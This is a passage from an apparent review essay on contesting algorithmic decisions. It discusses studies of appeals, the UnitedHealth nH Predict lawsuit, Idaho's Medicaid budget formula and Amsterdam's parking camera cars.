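People may prefer a reviewer who is no more accurate than the software. The two experiments collected opinions from 490 people and the holiday-rental study from another 21, but none of these people had a real decision that could be corrected. Karusala's interviews include several real corrections, such as the successful appeal in Boston, but people, not software, had made the original decisions.

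*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, cited by Karusala and colleagues) examines how staff used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This suggests that people do not always defer to a score.

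However, the hotline staff were making the first decision, whereas a bank's reviewer sees a case only after the bank has refused the loan. The reviewer may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague, but also has the applicant's own evidence. The hotline study doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

This gap affects whether the bank should offer human review if its only aim is to reduce errors. The earlier example assumed that reviewers judge 90 per cent of cases correctly, and none of these studies provides a measured figure to replace it. To get one, researchers would need to give reviewers appeals for which the correct answer is known.

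### What experts think stands in the way

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation how public bodies could make their systems explainable and contestable. The experts worked at European universities and public institutions, and some had helped to prepare the EU's AI Act. Each sorted 40 cards that named ways to explain or contest a decision. They then discussed a system that the French benefits agency CAF uses to predict welfare fraud. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 of them a year for investigation. The experts had to advise both the agency and a fictional person whom the system had flagged.

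Most experts easily grouped the cards about explanation, but they scattered the cards about contestation under headings such as control, appeals, legal remedies and auditing. Several did not know the design research on contestability, and they were generally more familiar with court action than with resolving disputes outside court. Since people like them help write laws and standards, this may partly explain why the rules give so little detail about internal appeals, the kind our bank has to run.

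The experts also worried that a law's purpose could get lost by the time a public agency applies it. Legislators write the text, standards bodies turn it into technical requirements, national authorities enforce it, and a public agency has to build the system. At each step, people may interpret the law differently, and nobody is clearly responsible for settling what it requires. Lawyers, engineers and designers could help one another, but they use the same words in different senses, and one expert described working across disciplines as "painful".

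One expert predicted that an agency with a proper appeals process would be "submerged by requests and contestation". If managers share this fear, they have a reason to keep appeals hard to find. City practitioners likewise cited limited staff and money in interviews. Like Almada, the experts suggested reducing later challenges by involving citizens in a system's design.

Another expert thought the flagged person "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that counted against people like her and she could do little about them. An appeal would not help if the agency had applied its policy as intended. Like the people in the holiday-rental interviews, several experts therefore saw more promise in collective challenges, but they thought Europe had not sufficiently explored the legal and other routes for bringing them.

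The interviews collected experts' informed opinions about what would go wrong, rather than observations of agencies trying to run appeals. All the experts worked in Europe, and the researchers found some of them through their own networks. The interviews identify plausible obstacles but don't show whether unclear rules hold agencies back more than a lack of money or will.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

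In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined what organisations did when people challenged them. They collected cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the news. They found 87 candidates and kept 43 in which identifiable people or groups had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded all 43, and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the person checking had found further documents.

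The researchers identified six types of response. The table gives an example of each.

| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions" | The customer received compensation |
| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | NEDA later acknowledged the problem and shut the chatbot down |
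| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | A court disagreed |
| Defending the system | The British prime minister called the 2020 school grading algorithm "robust" | The government abandoned the algorithm's grades |
| Keeping information secret | Teachers in Houston could not at first examine the proprietary model that rated them | They obtained a favourable settlement |
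| Making small concessions or delaying | Amazon appealed against a regulator's fine and continued the disputed practice | Little has changed so far |

Most of these defences eventually failed, but only after opponents had spent time and money overcoming them. A defence can also reveal a second problem. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the technology. If the chief was right, the officers who should have caught the software's mistake did not.

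Our bank could combine several of these responses. It could say that a credit agency calculated the score, call the refusal an isolated error, and offer the applicant a loan without changing the model. She would get her loan, but the bank would still refuse other applicants with loans abroad.

Pi and colleagues also identify five factors that shaped the outcomes. People were more likely to succeed when they could document a harm and trace it to a particular organisation, and when they formed coalitions and attracted publicity. Their chances also improved if the organisation had an affordable alternative, and if a court or regulator could force it to act. The fifth factor was how people framed the problem. The Houston teachers, for example, argued that the school district had denied them a fair process, so they did not have to win a technical argument about a formula they could not see.

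Four disputes, over British school grades, Stanford University's allocation of COVID-19 vaccines, NEDA's chatbot and the chatbot Lee-Luda, each ended in the year they began. In each case, the harm was immediate and clearly linked to an institution's decision, and the institution could easily switch to an alternative. British schools, for instance, could use their teachers' grades. By contrast, a dispute over Medicaid budgets in Idaho has continued for fourteen years.

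Two disputes over data show most clearly why enforcement matters. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who sued it under American copyright law. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so even a large coalition will fail if nobody can enforce its demands. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, because they derived the factors from the same cases they use to illustrate them, and the cases differ in many respects at once. Anthropic and Clearview AI, for example, faced different laws, opponents and kinds of harm. The factors are still a useful checklist for someone deciding how to challenge an organisation. An applicant could use it to find out early whether the bank or the credit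 agency was responsible for an error, and which regulator had power over each.

### Why visible cases cannot give a success rate

Unlike the experiments, the 43 cases include real corrections, such as restored benefits and revised grades. But they do not reliably show how often contestation succeeds, because people usually hear of disputes that were dramatic, reached court or attracted a campaign. They rarely hear about a clerk who corrected an error after one telephone call, or about someone who gave up after the first refusal.

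Suppose 10,000 people challenge decisions and organisations correct 6,000 of those decisions, a success rate of 60 per cent. If the news covers one in 1,000 of the successful challenges and one in 100 of the others, researchers who rely on news stories will find 6 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 13 per cent. If journalists prefer stories about victories, and cover one in 100 of the successes and one in 1,000 of the failures, researchers will find 60 successes and 4 failures, or 94 per cent. They could not work out the true rate from the published stories alone.

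The way Pi and colleagues chose their cases adds to the problem. The two academic studies they drew on covered harmful incidents and decisions to abandon algorithmic systems, so some cases were available partly because a system had ended. They also stopped adding cases once new ones revealed nothing different. This is a sensible way to find the range of responses, but it doesn't show how common each one is, because a hundred similar appeals against refused loans would add little more to the collection than one.

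It is also unclear what the rate would measure. Many of the 43 cases, such as residents opposing a data centre and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, do not concern a decision about a person. Whether a case succeeded can also depend on whose interests are considered. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended, so the public gained a safeguard while the families were still waiting for an outcome.

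Researchers would need an organisation's complete record of challenges, including those that people dropped, to calculate a meaningful rate. The public register of appeals that Abiri proposes could supply much of this record if organisations had to enter every challenge they received, not just the ones they chose to review.

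## Healthcare: diagnoses and coverage decisions

A hospital may use software to help diagnose a patient, while her insurer uses other software to help decide whether to pay for her treatment. She may want to challenge either decision. The hospital generally shares her interest in a correct diagnosis, but the insurer saves money when it refuses to pay. A diagnosis is also rarely fully automated, since a doctor usually makes it with the software's help.

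### What patients need to know about a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the GDPR's vague requirement to provide meaningful information about an automated decision. For a diagnosis, this could mean anything from a full scientific justification to a note that a machine reached it from health data. They suggest giving patients enough information to contest the diagnosis. They argue for a right to effective contestation, in which the patient can demand an adequate explanation, because a right only to say "I disagree" would be worthless.

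Their argument starts from patients' existing rights to privacy and to protect themselves against discrimination and harm. A diagnostic system can threaten these rights by using sensitive or outdated records, learning from biased data, making mistakes, or encouraging doctors to rely on it too much. Patients can protect themselves only if they can contest all of these, and to do that they need 13 pieces of information.

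| What the patient may contest | What the hospital must be able to tell her |
|---|---|
| Use of data | The types of data about her, and their sources |
| Bias | What data the system learned from, who labelled them, and how anyone tested for bias |
| Performance | How accurate the system is, how anyone measured this, the key inputs behind her diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration |
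| Division of labour | What the system did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible |

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so the only thing the hospital must tell every patient is that the doctor used advice from an AI system. But it must have the rest of this information ready, and staff who can explain it.

Accuracy figures are more useful to some patients than to others. Suppose a screening system detects 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy people, and 1 patient in 100 has cancer. Among 10,000 patients, it will correctly flag 90, miss 10 and wrongly flag 495. A flagged patient has only about a 15 per cent chance of having cancer, which is a good reason to ask for another test before surgery. A cleared patient has about a 0.1 per cent chance, so the figures give her little basis for contesting the result,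 even if she is one of the 10 whose cancer was missed. She would need a fact about herself, such as a family history missing from her record.

Five of the 13 items describe the system as a whole, and Huang and Grote would call them justification. The others concern the patient's own case and probably help her more. If the information suggests that the system may be biased, Ploug and Holm would let her have the hospital investigate her case, for example by running the system again with her sex or ethnicity changed. For other kinds of error, they do not specify who should review the diagnosis or what the hospital must do if its explanation is poor.

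### Objections to the right

One objection is that patients have never needed this much information. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that informed consent requires people to know a treatment's risks and benefits, but not how it works. Ploug and Holm can largely accept this, because much of their list resembles a medicine leaflet and nothing on it requires a patient to understand the model's calculations.

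Like Vredenburgh, they apply the same standard to people, so patients should be able to contest a human diagnosis too. This would require different information, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, and they leave it to others to list what patients would need.

Another worry is that explainable systems may be less accurate. Ploug and Holm reply that their requirements do not reduce the performance of any type of AI, because hospitals need only describe how developers built the system and which inputs mattered most. They seem too optimistic about identifying those inputs. A deep learning model that reads scans does not come with a list of reasons, and the methods for producing one can mislead, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed for loans. A hospital could therefore keep its most accurate model but be unable to tell a patient reliably why the model flagged her.

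The same researchers have since asked for more. *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022) lists 14 items instead of 13, and Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Holm (2024) adds rights to a second opinion and to refuse the use of AI altogether. Refusing is simpler for a patient than contesting because she doesn't have to find an error, but she loses any benefit from the system. A hospital that has reorganised its work around the software may also have too few staff to offer care without it.

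### Clinicians who contest the software

Some proposals instead give professionals the means to contest AI decisions. Ploug and Holm summarise the principles that Hirsch's group drew from its tool for rating psychotherapists. Designers should improve accuracy by introducing the tool in phases and rewarding expert users for feedback, let users trace a summary score back to its origins, and record users' disagreements. If the tool gave a therapist a low rating for empathy, for example, she could find the passages that lowered it and add a note to the record, before her manager reads it, explaining that her client had asked for blunt advice.

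This arrangement suits the therapist well, because the tool rates her work and she knows what happened in the session. It does less for her client, who might think that a high rating was undeserved. Ploug and Holm similarly argue that design for expert users improves systems before patients encounter them but does not establish what a patient may demand afterwards.

In some cases only a clinician can object to a model's output. Guzey and colleagues (2022) worked on models that recognise illness caused by infection in premature babies. They put explanations into clinical context to help doctors notice when a model had classified a baby wrongly. The parents could still contest the doctor's conclusion, but they could rarely detect the model's error themselves.

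### When patient, doctor and software disagree

A disputed diagnosis can involve three parties (the doctor, the AI system and the patient), whereas a loan dispute has two. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three ways a doctor can respond to a disagreement with an AI system: defer to it, overrule it, or ask another human. None of these determines what should happen if the patient also disagrees.

Suppose an AI system flags a scan as probable cancer, the doctor thinks the spot is a harmless scar, and the patient wants a biopsy. She is contesting a human decision, using the software's output as evidence. Most rules about contesting automated decisions would not help her, although she may have the strongest case of all. If the doctor had accepted the flag and the patient thought it was wrong, she would be contesting both the software and the doctor. Gerdes (2025) mentions the worry that an unexplained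 system could produce a "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows the machine and the patient follows the doctor.

The law gives her limited help. Article 22 lets her express her view, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that nobody has to act on it. Quebec's Law 5 is more specific. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, a health body must tell people when it bases a decision exclusively on automated processing and, on request, give them the reasons and main factors. It must also let them submit observations to someone in a position to review the decision. But the rule may not apply if a doctor signs off on the output, just as Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer does.

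### Little time and no certain answer

A patient with a suspected blood infection may need antibiotics within hours and may be too ill to read an explanation, so the hospital has to decide in advance how to proceed while an AI's output is in dispute. If a few doses of antibiotics are much safer than an untreated infection, the doctor can treat the patient first and contest the software's output later. When the disputed treatment is surgery to remove an organ, the dispute has to be resolved first, because the operation cannot be reversed.

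The correct diagnosis may also be unknown when the patient objects. A biopsy might settle whether a spot is cancer, but it carries risks. For some conditions, doctors can only wait and see. Treatment may also remove the evidence, since a patient who takes antibiotics and recovers may never learn whether she had an infection. A reviewer will often be unable to determine whether the system was right, so it makes more sense to ask which further test would resolve the disagreement at an acceptable risk.

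A second opinion helps only to the extent that it is independent. Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist misses 10 per cent of cancers for unrelated reasons. If she read the scans without seeing the tool's output, she would catch nine of the ten it missed. She would catch four or five if she saw the output and followed it half the time, and none if she always followed it. A patient who travels to another hospital may get the same error again if both hospitals bought the same product. Under Ploug and Holm's list or the general design frameworks, she would not necessarily find out which product the second hospital uses.

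### How nH Predict estimates a patient's care

Ploug and Holm restrict their requirements to diagnosis, where decisions should serve the patient's interests. They suggest that people may need more than these requirements where interests conflict, as in law and finance. By that reasoning, people contesting insurance decisions would also need more.

The best-known dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide coverage under Medicare, the US public health insurance mostly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict to estimate how much nursing or rehabilitation a patient needs after a serious illness or injury. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of about six million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

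Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, a margin of less than five hours for a 20-day stay. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as "a guide".

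### What the lawsuit can decide

The plaintiffs first had to get into court, although none of them had completed the four levels of appeal that the law normally requires before Medicare patients can sue. At the first two levels, an independent review organisation considers the denial and then reconsiders it. An administrative law judge hears the third appeal, and the Medicare Appeals Council hears the fourth.

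The plaintiffs alleged that finishing the appeals process was practically impossible. They said that UnitedHealth issued another denial whenever a patient won, and that if an appeal reached a late stage, the company paid the claim, which ended the process. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals because these allegations, if true, made the process futile. The judge also noted that patients had to pay for care or go without it while they appealed, and that some had allegedly suffered worse injuries or died. He had to assume at that stage of the case that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did any of this.

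Federal law then blocked five of the seven claims. The remaining two, for breach of contract and good faith, depend on a sentence in the insurance documents stating that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court will therefore consider who or what made the decisions. It does not have to decide whether nH Predict was accurate or whether Gene Lokken needed more rehabilitation.

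The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also hand over records of its internal AI review board and the projected savings on this kind of care. But it can withhold the model's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, because the magistrate judge did not think they were relevant to a contract claim. The order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but a higher denial rate alone does not show that the denials were wrong.

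The dispute is now partly about money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance, because the company did not deliver the review by professionals that it had promised. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from claiming damages over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies any liability.

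As of December 2026, the court has not ruled on the merits. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients. At that time, the court expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have moved, because in September the judge asked both sides to propose extensions.

### What appeal rates show

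Social media posts about the lawsuit have claimed that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate". The figure comes from the allegation that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. The plaintiffs also allege, according to Potter, that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody appeals the remaining denials, so the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 100 per cent.

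Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter cites an analysis of 2023 data by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on whether to approve care in advance and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. Appeals therefore reversed roughly 307,000 denials, just under 10 per cent of the total. If everyone had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent. The true share probably lies between these extremes. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many others may have been too ill to try.

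A low appeal rate also gives the insurer less reason to be careful. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 10,000 patients care worth $5,000 each, and every patient who appeals wins. If 12 per cent appeal, the insurer pays $6 million and keeps $44 million. If 0.2 per cent appeal, it pays $100,000 and keeps $49.9 million.

If the allegation about repeated denials is true, even the success rate is misleading. A patient who wins three appeals and gives up after the fourth denial has won every appeal she made, but she still has to pay for her care. A useful register would track patients rather than denial letters, and record how many days of care each patient received after winning an appeal.

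Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose bringing in humans only on appeal, which would save professionals' time and let them concentrate on disputed cases. This might work if nearly everyone with a good case appealed. At an appeal rate of 12 per cent, however, no human would examine 88 of every 100 refusals. An insurer could reasonably automate approvals this way, but a person needs to review each refusal before it is issued.

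### US rules on AI in coverage decisions

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a doctor or other suitable professional to review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In guidance from February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, said that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must consider the patient's own condition, medical history and doctor's recommendations.

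In the Lokken case, this guidance would have required someone to reassess the patient before the payments stopped. But it would be hard to enforce against an insurer whose employees examine each patient and still end coverage on the predicted day in nearly every case. An auditor would need to compare the predictions with the decisions and check whether staff who departed from them were penalized.

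Some states have their own rules. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and bars insurers' AI tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients. The law probably does not protect people in Medicare Advantage, because federal standards override most state laws on those plans. A court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth for the same reason. Patients therefore need to know what kind of insurance they have to tell which rules apply.

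Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has begun a pilot called WISeR to reduce spending on wasteful or inappropriate services. Madley and Wolf (2026) report in *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* that the software company Palantir is one of four companies in the consortium behind the pilot's Arizona vendor, Zyter. A patient refused care in Arizona might have to find out which of these organisations could correct a mistake, as a borrower might have to do with a bank and a credit agency.

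### Idaho's secret formula

One of the longest disputes over an algorithm arose in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget for care at home or in the community, so that they do not have to live in an institution. In 2011 many of them found that the state had sharply cut their budgets. When they asked how it had calculated the new amounts, officials called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it.

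People affected by the cuts sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho. Through the court they obtained the formula, which the state had derived statistically from past records. The state had discarded most of those records because of errors and gaps, so the remaining ones were a poor guide to what people needed.

Their main argument relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a state that takes away a benefit people are entitled to to explain why and give them a fair chance to object. People had no such chance if the notice stated only a new amount, and a hearing could not make up for an arbitrary formula. In 2016 the federal judge agreed that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He also found that participants needed suitable representatives to help them appeal, since many had disabilities that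 made it hard to argue a case alone.

The victory did not produce a sound formula. Under a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a new way to set budgets, but Pi and colleagues still considered the dispute unresolved after fourteen years. A court can forbid an arbitrary calculation much faster than officials can design, test and explain a better one, and people still need care, and a budget for it, in the meantime.

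The plaintiffs in Idaho needed the formula because they claimed it was arbitrary. The plaintiffs in Minnesota claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who would decide, so the court has let the company withhold its source code. Because UnitedHealth is a private company, its patients could not simply repeat the constitutional argument from Idaho. The evidence people obtain therefore depends on which legal claims they can bring, as well as on what would reveal the error.

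### The guidance a hospital or insurer would need

To handle these disputes, staff would need answers to at least the following questions, and the answers differ between a diagnosis and a coverage decision. Neither a list of information nor a general right to human review would provide those answers.

| Question | A hospital might decide | An insurer might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object? | The patient, a relative acting for her, or any clinician treating her | The patient, a relative acting for her, or her doctor |
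| What happens meanwhile? | Staff give the safer treatment and postpone irreversible steps if they can | The insurer keeps paying for care that has already begun |
| Who reviews the case? | A clinician who has not seen the tool's output | An outside clinician with no target linked to the tool |
| What must the reviewer ask? | Which test or observation would settle the disagreement? | Does this patient still meet the conditions for coverage? |
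| How quickly? | Within minutes or hours in an emergency | Before the patient must leave or start paying |
| What follows if she succeeds? | A new test or a changed diagnosis, and a report to whoever monitors the tool | Payment, and no new denial unless her condition has changed |

An insurer that pays during every appeal will sometimes pay for care that the patient did not need, and more patients will appeal if appealing is free. But the court in Minnesota noted an earlier case in which it had found no irreparable harm because benefits continued during the appeal. For a patient learning to walk again, a few more weeks of paid care may be worth more than a refund after she has gone home.

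The rule against repeated denials would need careful wording, because a recovering patient's condition changes from week to week. The insurer could issue a new denial if a clinician examined the patient again and recorded what had improved since the last ruling, but a new prediction from the same tool would not be enough.

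## Smart cities: decisions made in public space

Cities use software to help decide who gets a parking fine and how fast an electric car charges at a public station. A person can be subject to such a decision just by driving down a street, and many of these decisions affect a whole neighbourhood. Camera cars that check parking in Dutch cities are a useful test of contestability because they lead to millions of small penalties a year and drivers already have a formal right to object.

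### From a photograph to a fine

Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Amsterdam uses camera cars to check parking. Suppose a florist stops outside her shop to unload. A camera car drives past, and its software reads her number plate, looks it up in a national parking register and finds no payment or permit. She has five minutes after the scan to pay, but she doesn't, because unloading is exempt.

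An inspector then checks four photographs to see whether the software misread the plate or an exception applies. If unsure, the inspector can send a colleague on a scooter to check. But the florist had shut the van's doors and was inside the shop with a bucket of tulips, so the photographs show an ordinary parked van. The inspector approves the fine, and the city's tax office looks up the owner and sends her a letter.

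She has six weeks to object. She can see the photographs on a website, with bystanders and other number plates obscured. She sends the city a delivery note that shows the time. If the city rejects her objection, she can go to court.

The fined driver is in a much better position than our loan applicant because she knows the rule, the evidence and the deadline, and the city can cancel the fine outright. Amsterdam added the inspector's check after it started using the cars and found that some drivers had good reasons for not paying.

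### Half a million wrong fines a year

Even so, DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reports a calculation by the Dutch data protection authority that one in ten fines from camera-car scans is unjustified. The authority estimates that the cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to three to five million fines, about 500,000 of them wrong. The error rate is therefore 10 per cent if there are five million fines, but 17 per cent if there are three million. Because there is only one wrong fine for every 500 to 750 scans, a system can assess nearly every car correctly and still produce this many wrong fines.

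*Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, links wrongful fines to the limitations of scan cars. Appjection, a service that helps drivers object to fines, says the cars often miss situations such as loading, which a traffic warden on foot would notice.

Member of parliament Schilder asked the government whether half a million wrong fines pointed to a structural problem (*Vragen van het lid Schilder*, 2026). The minister replied that parking enforcement was the municipalities' responsibility and declined to intervene (Gemeente.nu, *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto's zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten*, 2026). The minister also noted that in the municipalities the authority had studied, an employee checks each result before the city issues a fine. If that check is meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.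 The florist's right to object comes from ordinary Dutch administrative law, which also requires cities to prepare decisions carefully and give reasons for them.

The authority described objecting as laborious, slow and opaque, and found that only 40 to 62 per cent of motorists persist and get their fines cancelled. According to the magazine LINDA, an older survey by the broadcaster NOS found that Utrecht and Rotterdam granted 75 per cent of objections, Amsterdam 66 per cent and The Hague 37 per cent. The Hague might issue fewer incorrect fines, judge objections more strictly or receive more weak objections, so these differences do not show which city makes the fewest mistakes.

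These rates also do not show how many wrong fines remain. Many people will reasonably decide that contesting an €81 fine is not worth an evening of paperwork. If one in ten of the 500,000 wrongly fined drivers objected and 62 per cent of them won, cities would cancel 31,000 fines and leave 469,000 in place, totalling about €38 million a year.

### A charging station that explained itself

Alfrink's first study concerned a decision with lower stakes. Some of Amsterdam's public charging stations charge cars faster when solar power is available and slower when demand on the grid is high. The city, a design agency and several research partners developed a prototype that would tell drivers why their car was charging at that speed.

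TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation* describes a test in which researchers attached a tablet to a cardboard copy of a charging station and placed it at a fast-charging site. Nine drivers tried it in two rounds, while a researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control. The tablet listed the rules that affected the charging speed, including one that gave shared cars priority, and showed a receipt at the end. The design also let users file a complaint if they thought the speed was unfair.

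The project's documents were based on the assumption that truthful information would let drivers judge whether the system was fair, and so help them accept it. Most of the drivers were largely indifferent to the automation and found the information a burden. Several mistook the rules for options they could choose. After learning that drivers could not choose the rules, one asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?"

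The exception was the priority for shared cars. None of the nine drove one, and some thought the rule unfair or wondered who had decided what counted as a shared car. They objected to the policy, and cared about the software mainly because it carried that policy out. But hardly anyone considered trying to change the rule. Most said they would look for another charging station, and one would complain on Twitter.

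The study involved only nine drivers and a cardboard charging station, so it cannot show how many people would complain about a real one, especially since people rely less on city charging than on charging at home or work. But it gives good reason to doubt that explanations will prompt people to contest a decision they see no way to influence.

Murray-Rust and colleagues have since proposed three conditions for meaningful transparency in "civic AI", meaning AI in public services and city infrastructure. The information must relate to people's lives, it must be technically possible to produce, and people must be able to act on it. The charging screen met the second condition but largely failed the third.

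The florist's photographs meet all three conditions for her own fine, but she cannot learn from them whether the city also fined other shopkeepers on her street while they were unloading. Murray-Rust and colleagues want transparency to help people realise that they belong to a group that a system treats unfairly.

### A video about rubbish, and what officials made of it

For *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink's group used speculative design, inventing a system and asking officials what would stop it from working. The researchers hired a filmmaker to make a two-minute video about a camera car that detects rubbish on the street and helps the city decide where to send its collectors. Seven academic experts assessed a rough cut before the group finished the video.

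In the video, people avoid public places because they feel watched, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and the model becomes outdated, so rubbish piles up where no truck goes. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official, and agree with the city on what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data, has a person check the images, and regularly retrains the model.

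Between May and September 2022, the group showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed each of them. The researchers identified 13 challenges from the interviews and grouped them under public participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

Some of the challenges concerned what residents know. For example, people had wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded the likenesses of passers-by. Even specialists misread technical figures. One official said that colleagues had taken a score of 0.8, which measured how closely a model outlined objects, to mean that the model was 80 per cent accurate.

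Other challenges arose inside city hall. Officials wanted residents to reach someone through the existing central telephone number, so that they would not have to work out whether a problem involves an algorithm. But the person who answers needs to understand the system or know who does. One official compared the likely workload to that of freedom-of-information requests, on which staff were two years behind. Another said the city is too quick to treat people who object as difficult, when ten similar complaints might mean something is wrong.

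Several officials also worried about "reporting inequality". Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result. The city had hoped camera cars would correct this imbalance, but the imbalance could return if the city adjusts the system in response to complaints.

### The five contestability loops

From the interviews, Alfrink developed a model of how challenges should travel through a city government. It starts with the ordinary course of democratic decisions. Residents elect a council, politicians set policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software and city staff make decisions about residents. The model adds five loops through which people can dispute the results:

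1. People contest individual decisions. The florist objects, and the city cancels her fine.
2. People take part in developing the system. Shopkeepers who try an early version might point out that a van can look parked while its driver is unloading.
3. People take part in making policy. They might ask for more loading bays, or argue that the city should not use camera cars at all.
4. The city looks for patterns across decisions and objections and reports them to the developers. If many cancelled fines involve vans on one street, the developers could require a second scan ten minutes later.
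5. The city reports the same patterns to its politicians. If the cause is a confusing rule, the council can rewrite it.

Suppose the cars wrongly fine 60 unloading drivers a month on the florist's street, 12 of them object, and 9 win. With only the first loop, the city cancels 9 fines, keeps the other 51, and issues another 60 the next month. If staff record why they cancelled each fine and where it was issued, those nine cases could be enough to reveal the cause, and the fourth loop could prevent most future wrongful fines.

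Acting on repeated objections requires someone whose job is to look for patterns in them, and developers or politicians who have to respond. The model shows where the information should go, but it does not specify how many similar objections should trigger a review or set a deadline for the reply. Amsterdam had part of this process in place when the researchers did their interviews. Staff who checked the software's output could report faults to developers, but residents could not use the same system. The city also did not routinely update existing software when a new council changed its policy.

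Recent disputes show that complaints lead to wider changes unevenly. In Haren, part of the municipality of Groningen, business owners with expensive permits were fined after new parking rules left them unsure where they could park. A councillor raised the matter, and the alderman for traffic cancelled the recent fines in the village centre (OOG Groningen, *Gemeente scheldt parkeerboetes in centrum Haren kwijt na onduidelijkheid*, 2026). In Den Bosch, the city reversed fines for hundreds of drivers who had valid exemptions for part of the centre, blaming a technical problem (Omroep Brabant, *Honderden ten onrechte beboet in Bossche binnenstad*, 2026). Drivers in both places benefited without having to contest their fines individually.

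Another complaint to Groningen's politicians, about parking fines for businesses, failed. Businesses can link up to five number plates to a parking account but have to activate the right one, and those that forget may receive an €82 fine. The city executive refused to change the system because it thought many owners were avoiding the cost of extra permits (OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026)). In a similar case in Zwolle, where a resident with a permit and two cars received two €81 fines, a court ruled that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves (Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026)). A court can apply this rule to one driver, but the city decides whether to redesign the app so that fewer people forget.

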